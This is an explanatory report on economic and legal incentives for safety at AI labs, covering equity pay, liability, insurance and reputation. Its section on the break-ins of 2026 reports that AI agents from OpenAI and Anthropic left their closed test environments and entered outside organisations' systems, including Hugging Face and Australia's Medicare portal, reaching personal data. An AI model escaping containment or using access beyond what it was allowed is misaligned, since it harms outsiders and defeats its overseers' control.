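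Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Labs have legitimate secrets, and a rival could profit from a leaked design. Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If employees don't know what they are allowed to say, the safest choice for their careers is to say nothing. The researchers' rare skills did not protect them, since losing three safety staff did not threaten OpenAI's survival the way losing nearly all its employees would have in 2023.

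### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that their capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

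The number of signers rose quickly. Akrolsmir's copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, of the share of each lab's employees who had signed by the first evening.

| Lab | Signatures | Employees | Share |
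|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's total later reached 394 signatories, according to Korbak and colleagues, or under 4 per cent of its employees. The percentages understate support among researchers, because the staff numbers include sales and other departments, and many senior scientists signed.

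Signatories of the 2023 letter threatened OpenAI's board with mass resignation, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* made no demand of any employer. It did not ask companies to slow down at that time, as Nolan notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei signed it and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Because employees and management were asking for the same thing, *Pacing the Frontier* is poor evidence of what employees could win against management's wishes.

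The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, a signer and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that it helped to "establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Like the developers in Austin's game, a lab considering slowing down needs to expect the others to do the same. Each lab now knows that senior people at its rivals share its worry. But the letter bound nobody, so a lab that slowed down would still risk the others not following.

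Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November 2026, proposes a stronger form of coordination. Suppose OpenAI wants its researchers to build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. Organised employees at OpenAI could refuse, and ask Anthropic's employees to threaten to strike if Anthropic built one. Neither company would then need to fear that the other would get there first, though Meta or a Chinese lab could still build such a model.

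American law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union, but a danger to the public generally doesn't count as a working condition. Employees may strike over such a danger, but the company may then dismiss them. Astral Codex Ten expects labs to hesitate to do so, because good researchers are nearly irreplaceable, and acknowledges that an agreement between employees of two rival companies might be illegal. It also warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027, which would end their bargaining power just as the risks increased.

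Organised employees would not necessarily want more safety. In 2023, OpenAI's employees organised within days, without a union, and used their power to overrule the board that supervised the company. Employees' demands may depend partly on what they own.

### What shares reward

Take an invented engineer who holds $10 million in a lab's shares. An early release would raise the share price by 2 per cent, a gain of $200,000 for the engineer. It would also bring a 2 per cent chance of a failure that cuts the price by 10 per cent. The engineer's expected loss is

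0.02 × 0.10 × $10 million = $20,000,

which is a tenth of the gain. The chance of failure would have to exceed 20 per cent before the early release cost the engineer money on average. At a 2 per cent chance, even a failure that made the shares worthless would only cancel the gain.

Suppose that the lab is worth $50 billion, and that a failure would cost outsiders $100 billion.

| | Gain from early release | Expected loss from failure | Balance |
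|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $200,000 | $20,000 | +$180,000 |
| All shareholders, including the engineer | $1 billion | $100 million | +$900 million |
| Outsiders | None | $2 billion | −$2 billion |

The engineer and the funders both want the early release, although it leaves everyone, taken together, $1.1 billion worse off. Owning shares gives engineers a reason to care about the share price, which reflects harm to outsiders only if that harm eventually costs the company money. The outsiders' loss could be ten times larger without changing the first two rows.

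Shares do little to discourage hidden action inside the company. This engineer owns one five-thousandth of the lab. In the earlier example, an engineer could avoid losing $5,000 by skipping a review worth $100,000 to the firm. This engineer's share of that $100,000 would be only $20. So shares may influence which releases engineers support without making them more careful when nobody is watching.

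When engineers can sell their shares also matters. If the early release only brings forward income that the lab would have earned anyway, most of the 2 per cent rise may disappear within a few years. An engineer who had to keep the shares for five years might gain only 0.1 per cent, or $10,000, and would prefer to avoid the $20,000 expected loss. By contrast, OpenAI's employees in November 2023 had a buyer ready to pay them within weeks.

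However, the money from selling shares can make employees more independent. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign in protest, while someone with $10 million in shares they can't yet sell has a strong reason to stay quiet. Anthropic's stock-market listing, which *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, should eventually free many employees in this way. Some people also care less about the money than this example assumes. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI, has pledged to donate his equity.

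### Paying risk evaluators in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes paying the employees who decide whether a model is safe to release in cash instead of shares. These employees usually receive much of their pay in shares, which would probably lose value if they decided against a release. Under the proposal, they could recommend a delay without making themselves poorer.

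Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for fixed salaries supports the idea, because it is hard to measure how honestly someone has assessed a risk. The cost is also manageable. One commenter on the post estimated that mid-level researchers earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing equity with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year for 1,000 employees, or about $30 million for 50 evaluators.

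The post quotes an objection that evaluators with shares are more convincing because their warnings visibly cost them money. But a company that ignores a well-founded warning unless the evaluator has made a sacrifice manages risk poorly. The sacrifice also works as a signal only if evaluators are willing to make it rather than stay silent to protect their savings.

Another reply is that shares give evaluators a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. This is true, but in the example that incentive is worth $20,000, compared with $200,000 for approving the release. The incentive is stronger if evaluators can't sell their shares for many years, but it still covers only disasters that lower the share price, and evaluators already have a personal interest in avoiding a catastrophe that could hurt them and their families. Another commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would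 pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. That would reward the right outcome, but somebody would have to decide when it had happened, possibly decades later.

Paying evaluators only in cash also raises practical problems. A lab would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and researchers might refuse a transfer that meant giving up shares in a fast-growing company. Those who accepted might still own shares from an earlier job at the lab, so the lab would need to make them sell. Executives also take part in release decisions, and this policy would not affect their shares.

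Paying evaluators only in cash would not remove pressure from their employer either. Boeing's authorized representatives, who checked designs for the regulator, depended on Boeing for their careers, and would have done so however it paid them. An evaluator at an AI lab who receives only cash can still lose a promotion or a job, so cash pay would work best if evaluators were also protected from dismissal and had the authority to delay a release.

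## Liability when software or an AI model causes harm

An evaluator with cash pay and a secure job can recommend a delay, but the lab's executives decide whether to accept it. Liability can give them a financial reason to do so. It changed the firm's decision in the earlier safety review example, provided that the victims could prove their case and the firm could afford to pay, neither of which is certain when software causes the harm.

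### How software vendors limit what they owe

Most software comes with a licence, which customers often accept by clicking a button. A typical licence disclaims any promise that the program will work and caps the vendor's liability at roughly the price paid. In 2000, Washington State's supreme court enforced such a licence against M. A. Mortenson, an American construction company that had submitted a bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding software. The ruling limited Mortenson's claim to the licence fee, even though the vendor had already sent a corrected version to some other customers.

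A licence binds only the people who accept it, so an outsider can still sue for *negligence*, which means failing to take reasonable care. But courts generally reject negligence claims for financial loss when the claimant has no injury or property damage. Suppose faulty software makes a crane drop a container and closes a port for a day. An injured dock worker can claim, but a shop that loses $50,000 in sales because its goods arrive late usually can't. The rule protects a firm from claims by thousands of distant businesses over one error, but leaves those businesses with the loss.

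These protections have limits. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites estimates of between $400 million and $1.5 billion for insured losses alone. Delta Air Lines, a CrowdStrike customer, sued over its cancelled flights. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, noting the airline's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault. Delta still had to prove this, but the ruling suggests that skipping such a simple test can expose a vendor to liability despite its contract.

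Product liability is easier on victims because they don't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect injured them. American courts developed these rules for physical goods. In a 1991 case about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, a federal appeals court ruled that the information in a book is not a product, but remarked that software that fails to do its job might be one. A chatbot is hard to classify because it is software, but the harm may come from what it writes.

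### Lawsuits over chatbots

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not about the ideas the chatbot expressed. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this and several similar lawsuits. A settlement creates no precedent, so other courts remain free to disagree with the judge.

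In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week to launch before a rival. If they prove this, the case will connect a deadline to an injury, which few studies of software quality have done. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. Among other defences, it argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, which also warn users not to treat the chatbot's answers as their only source of truth.

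Terms of use are a weaker defence when the victim never used the product. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. Adams had not agreed to any terms, but her estate still has to show that the chatbot helped to cause her death and that her son would not have acted the same way without it.

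In these cases, there may at least be a record of what the chatbot wrote. But someone who loses money to a fraudster using AI may never find out which company's model wrote the messages. Lawsuits therefore put more pressure on labs over harms that are easier to trace, which are not necessarily the most serious ones.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software is a product. It covers stand-alone programs, software used over the internet, and AI systems, as Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Many summaries use the original wording, "after 9 December", which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed.

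Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists duties to disclose evidence, presumptions that a product was defective, and liability for updates. Suppose a medical chatbot stops warning users about a dangerous combination of drugs after an update. The patient can't see the company's tests, but if the company refuses a court's order to disclose them, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive thus addresses hidden action by making a firm more likely to be held liable if it withholds what its engineers know, although a firm that never ran the tests has no results to disclose.

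The directive compensates only individuals, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, could not claim under it. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) notes that individuals can claim for personal injury and for damage to property, including property they use both privately and for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss. If an AI agent emptied a company's bank account, the company would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

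The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier et al., *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

### Duties and fines in the United States

American states have mostly imposed duties on labs rather than new rules on compensation for harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In October 2026, Anthropic earned about $3 million in revenue every 20 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a release date. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on duties and fines, as does California's SB 53, which protects some safety employees who report dangers.

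On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. An investigation does not itself compensate anyone, but if it leads to a case, the FTC can seek an order to change a company's conduct and sometimes refunds for consumers.

| Rule or action | Who brings the case | What a victim can get |
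|---|---|---|
| American lawsuits over chatbots | The injured person or the family | Damages or a settlement |
| EU directive | The injured person or the family | Compensation for injury and some property damage |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Nothing directly |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state | Nothing directly |
| FTC investigation | The FTC | Nothing from the investigation, possibly refunds later |

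Duties can still help victims indirectly. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards can carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. In 1932, a court held the owners of a tugboat responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Similarly, a victim could argue that a lab was negligent if it skipped a cheap test that a recognised standard recommended. A victim might also cite the lab's own published safety plan, although this gives the lab's lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague.

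### When the harm is larger than the firm

Even a victim with a perfect case can collect only what the defendant has. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called this the *judgment-proof problem*. A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. If a firm worth W faces a probability p of causing harm H, it expects to pay

p × min(H, W),

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. A firm worth $1 trillion that faces a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm therefore expects to pay $1 billion, not $10 billion.

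| Firm's worth | Possible harm | Expected harm at 0.1% | Expected payment | Share the firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |

Suppose the firm worth $1 trillion could halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by spending $2 billion on safety. The spending would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, so it would be worth doing. But the firm's expected payment would fall by only $500 million, so a firm that cared only about money would refuse. Funders and engineers who own shares would gain if it refused.

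Large firms avoid this problem when they can pay for the harm they cause. In 2025, Trout asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. He thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but such a bill might bankrupt Anthropic, which he valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic could now pay it too, because its cash reserves far exceed $20 billion.

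A larger firm can pay more in damages, but some harms would still exceed what it can pay. A lab becomes valuable partly because its models can do more, and more capable models may also do more damage. If a lab's value grows tenfold while the worst harm it could cause grows a hundredfold, the lab bears a smaller share of that harm than before.

A high valuation also overstates what victims would receive. Much of a lab's value comes from expected future profits, which could disappear after a disaster. Suppose the disaster cuts the value of the $1 trillion firm to $200 billion before anyone wins in court. The shareholders still lose $1 trillion in total, so they have as much reason to prevent the disaster as before. But the victims share only $200 billion, or 2 per cent of their losses.

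Trout credits the economist Randolph Beard with identifying a complication in the theory. If a disaster bankrupted the firm, it would have lost the money it spent on prevention anyway, so prevention effectively costs the firm slightly less than the amount it spends. At a 0.1 per cent risk of such a disaster, however, the discount on $1 billion of safety spending is only $1 million. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and one that found better results where the law required insurance.

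Nevertheless, Trout doubts that it is the main problem at the largest labs. Executives also care about future profits, their own power and things other than money. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, ready for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfidence, and the fact that a lab pays for safety research that its rivals can use for free. Trout is judging two people rather than testing the claim, but his judgement suggests that forcing a lab to hold more money would not be enough.

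### What compulsory insurance could add

Insurance can make an unlikely future loss affect this year's budget. It can also make accidents more likely, because a lab that no longer pays for them has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose a lab faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $2 billion accident, an expected loss of $20 million. Halving the risk would cut an uninsured lab's expected loss by $10 million a year, but would save nothing for a lab fully insured at a fixed premium. Insurance restores the incentive only if the insurer checks the lab's precautions and charges less for better ones, or refuses to cover a lab that won't take them.

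Trout asks when an insurer's checks outweigh moral hazard. He expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because market pressure protects those people least. Studies of pollution fit this pattern fairly well. Insurance seems to have reduced large accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, while its effect on frequent, small pollution ranged from a slight reduction to an increase.

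Existing insurance would cover little of the harm from an AI catastrophe. Trout reports that ordinary business policies probably cover many small AI accidents, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but they almost always exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each claim. He compares two ways a government could make labs buy more insurance.

| | The design Trout expects to fail | The design he recommends |
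|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and the firms that use their models | A few labs with the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, with exclusions | Specific catastrophes, without the usual exclusions |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a lab's own subsidiary | An outside insurer with a high financial rating |

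A lab that insures itself through a subsidiary gains no independent inspector. An outside insurer with $2 billion at stake would have reason to hire engineers and examine the lab's tests, and could then learn about actions that shareholders never see. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and bases its prices partly on what they find.

No such insurer exists for frontier AI, and the market may not create one. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. A policy that pays out up to $300 million would cost $18 million to $30 million. He expects most insurers to refuse to cover more than $500 million. He therefore suggests that labs form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. He also suggests that governments threaten to make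 insurance companies create a joint pool if the labs don't form a mutual.

The most serious objection is that insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate prices. Trout concedes that an insurer might have to rely on crude measures such as a lab's size. A price based on size might discourage a lab from growing recklessly, but it would not reward better testing. Insurers have also overlooked entire kinds of risk, such as pandemic lockdowns, which brought them heavy losses on business interruption policies.

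A single insurer could also work against safety. If courts judge labs by industry standards, an insurer that covers every lab can save money by keeping those standards low. Trout's answer is strict liability, under which a lab pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Governments that relied on insurers to supervise labs might also neglect to build their own expertise. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

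The insured sums are also small compared with the worst possible losses. A $2 billion policy would cover 0.02 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, and a lab worth $1 trillion could pay $2 billion without insurance. For the largest labs, the value of compulsory insurance therefore depends almost entirely on the inspections.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits American nuclear companies' liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues suggest using a similar limit to reward AI labs that obtain a safety certificate, though they acknowledge that the damage could exceed it. If the law limited the $1 trillion firm's liability to $20 billion, its expected payment for the $10 trillion disaster would fall from $1 billion to $20 million. The certificate would then have to replace nearly all of the incentive that liability had given the firm to prevent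 the disaster.

### Dividing safety between a lab and its customers

Labs sell many of their models to companies that build products with them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses how the two sides divide the work of making these products safe. In its example, several travel agencies use the same language model to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays the fine. In the basic version of the analysis, the model's provider owes nothing.

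The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies decide how much training to add before they compete for customers. Let K be the total safety training behind an agency's chatbot. The agency wants to minimise

D/K^β + λK,

where D measures how much accidents reduce its profit, β how quickly training prevents them, and λ the cost of one unit of training. (Tsoy splits D into two factors.) The best total is the point where one more unit of training costs as much as it saves:

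K = (βD/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

With D = 10,000, β = 1 and λ = 1, the agency wants 100 units. If the provider's training is worth 60 units to the agency, the agency adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the agency adds only 20, and the chatbot is no safer. The total rises only when the provider contributes more than 100. But if higher fines double D, the agency wants about 141 units.

The provider tends to do too little even for the industry's own good. Suppose extra training would cost it $6 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million, a net gain of $4 million for the industry. The provider pays for the training before it negotiates the fees. If it has half the bargaining power, it can recover only $5 million of the $10 million saved, so it skips the training.

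The agencies, by contrast, each invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals. This does not mean that they invest too much for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, and even an extension that includes it leaves out people who never buy anything.

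According to Tsoy, if the law shifts $4 million of an agency's expected accident costs to the provider, the provider raises its fee by $4 million, and neither side changes its safety training. Adding new liability to the existing liability gives both sides more reason to invest in training, but it also makes the business less profitable, which weakens that reason. The first effect is larger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

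The first result relies on strong assumptions. In this version, the provider and the agency negotiate over the agency's safety training as well as the fee, so the provider must be able to check how much training the agency does. The contract can't prevent shortcuts that the agency can hide. Both parties must also be able to pay damages. A travel agency with $1 million can't cover a $50 million claim, so making a wealthy provider liable would change who pays and probably how much care the provider takes.

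Tsoy excludes catastrophes, assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, and treats the agencies as identical. He also treats the provider as a single decision-maker, so his analysis can't show whether an engineer would follow the company's safety policy. The analysis is more useful for everyday errors than for the disasters that Trout wants labs to insure against.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety unless it is so strict that companies abandon the technology. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the company using a provider's model. Suppose that without any rule the provider contributes 60 units of safety and the company adds 40. In their analysis, if the provider cut its contribution to 30, the company would still add about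 40, and the product would reach only 70. If the government requires the company to bring the product to 90, the provider can cut its contribution to 30 because the company has to make up the difference, and total safety falls from 100 to 90. A suitable standard for both sides avoids this and can leave both better off, since neither can then leave the work to the other.

In Tsoy's model, the agencies already make up any shortfall on their own, so the provider can't exploit a weak rule. Tsoy attributes the difference between his result and that of Laufer and colleagues to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Neither analysis uses data on real companies. Researchers could test which is closer to the truth by tracking whether companies that know a lab has shortened its tests do more testing of their own.

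## Reputation after safety failures at AI labs

Customers can punish a careless lab without going to court. If they stop buying from it, the lab loses revenue over harm for which the law does not make it compensate the victims.

### Why a lab may have more to lose

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and journalists follow all of them closely. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on one main product, access to their models, whereas Google would still have its advertising after a scandal over its AI. Businesses that let a model write their code or handle customers' data need to trust it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argued that companies want models they can easily control and understand, so safety helps Anthropic sell. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes calls safety central to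 Anthropic's brand and warns that failures by its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could damage businesses' trust.

Customers can also leave quickly. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. As NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out, customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's computing costs are fixed. In October 2026, its revenue exceeded its commitments by only about $0.9 billion a month, so if customers had used its models a fifth less, revenue would not have covered them.

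Anthropic also relies on people who use Claude privately to recommend it at work, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes. If a scandal drove those people away, Anthropic could later lose business customers too.

### When customers punish a failure

Reputation punishes a failure only if somebody notices it, traces it to the right lab and takes their business elsewhere. Suppose a failure would cost a lab $10 billion if every customer knew about it and could easily switch. There is a 50 per cent chance that it comes to light and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance that investigators trace it to the lab. Only a quarter of the business at risk then leaves, because the other customers see no better supplier. The lab's expected loss is

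0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × $10 billion = $1 billion,

a tenth of what it would be if customers saw everything and could act on it.

Customers can't easily compare labs before a failure, either. In November 2026, Altman questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic fully understood each other's safety practices, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. A bank or hospital choosing between the two labs knows much less about those practices than the labs do.

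Some customers punish caution. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, whoever wins in court. Other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A lab worried about its reputation with the government may therefore set fewer limits on how people use its models.

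### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, several labs found that AI agents had left their closed test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

| Lab | Who was affected | How it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its AI agents were responsible | Three days after the attack ended, and eight days until OpenAI took responsibility |
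| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare portal, a government site for health data | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations in September | About three months |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, then a fourth | Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July and another in September | At least three months for the earliest |

Hugging Face noticed the attack but did not at first know where it came from, its co-founder Thomas Wolf told the BBC (Mediafax, *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*). OpenAI's employees did not know about it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Hugging Face then asked OpenAI for full records of the AI agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing capacity. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*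 (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's announcement prompted other labs to search their own systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic then found cases of its own, and Google and Meta followed with disclosures. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI within two months. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and promised to set up a task force with local experts.

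In one of Anthropic's cases, a model reached an individual's personal data (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*). Anthropic said it had notified those affected (Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*). In October, Hindustan Times described the cases as previously undisclosed, although they appear to be the ones Anthropic had announced in July and September. Customers could also miss such announcements, as the newspaper seems to have done.

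The labs that reported these cases had searched for them, and a lab that never searched would have seemed safer. Concern about reputation can therefore discourage a lab from searching, unless it expects outsiders to find the failure anyway.

Customers also had little self-interested reason to leave, because Hugging Face, Australian patients and the person whose data Anthropic's model reached were all outsiders. A business that used ChatGPT to write reports lost nothing when OpenAI's AI agents broke into somebody else's computers, although it might have feared being next. Other incidents did affect customers. In September, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

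If a New York Times report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) is accurate, the risk of a scandal did not make OpenAI's executives cautious. Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible for the models to be released on time. The report is based on messages the newspaper saw and on unnamed employees. In this account, engineers knew of the weakness and told the people in charge, so poor communication can't be the whole explanation. The executives either thought a scandal was unlikely or cared more about the release date.

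### Looking for a penalty

OpenAI's reported revenue rose after the attack. News reports put its annualised revenue at more than $40 billion on 13 August and at nearly $70 billion on 29 September. Axios reported the second figure from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. The two reports may not have measured the same thing. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, notes that labs seem to differ in how they count sales made through cloud companies.

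Even if the figures are right, they don't rule out a penalty. If OpenAI would have reached $75 billion without the attack, then the attack cost it $5 billion, even though it still rose to $70 billion.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed just as the company disclosed its first incidents, which could be a sign of a reputational penalty. Revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.96 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Together with half-year revenue of $16.29 billion, this implies growth of about 140 per cent in the second quarter.

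The slower growth could have other explanations. In June, the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). Growth also tends to slow as a company gets larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. In October, annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, a pace equal to about 48 per cent over three months. Growth did not accelerate, but customers who pay by use could have cut their spending at once, so the continued growth is some evidence against a large and lasting penalty.

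The number of customers is less informative. At the end of September, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025. The September count would still include a customer that spent $100,000 in the spring and left in August.

Corporate buyers were paying attention to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, since SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* discussed what the incidents meant for the people who run companies' computer security. But contracts are mostly private, so if a buyer quietly chose another supplier, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

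Ordinary software vendors lose about 0.6 per cent of their market value on average when news of a security flaw breaks. There was no comparable measure for OpenAI or Anthropic in the summer of 2026, because neither had listed shares. Investors in other technology companies reacted to Amodei's call for slower AI development, and the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion on 14 and 15 September. Hindustan Times reports that traders feared lower spending on chips, and that shares recovered partly because Amodei and Altman said their companies would not invest less.

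Safety concerns may also have delayed OpenAI's chance to raise money from the public. The company had planned to list its shares in 2026, but Bercea reports that Altman said it had delayed the listing to address safety concerns. However, OpenAI chose the delay, and AI shares had been falling, so safety may not have been the only reason.

### An offering priced above its range

Investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were available (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price*), even though the company's prospectus had more than 90 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. SpaceX used 38 pages for its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. They were at $88.91 by the end of the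 second day of trading, as Zinner reports.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing contained little that was new to investors, so their reaction to the filing is weak evidence that they don't care about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. In August, Gizmodo had already relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic would list public hostility to AI as a key risk. Companies also have legal reasons to mention every danger, and the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

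Investors can't escape extinction by buying shares in a supermarket instead of an AI lab, so fear of it hardly affects which shares they choose. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* made fun of this problem by drafting its own risk factors for the labs' lawyers.

A price above the range also shows little about how much the incidents lowered Anthropic's valuation, because the company set the range after the incidents became public. In late September, Reuters had reported a possible valuation of about $2 trillion. The range implied $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion, and the price of $83 a share implied about $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the September figure. The incidents may have contributed to the difference, but so may the troubles of chipmakers and cloud companies that autumn, or the $2 trillion figure may have been too optimistic. Many buyers may have cared more about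 Anthropic's growth, or about owning part of a frontier lab for the first time, than about the incidents.

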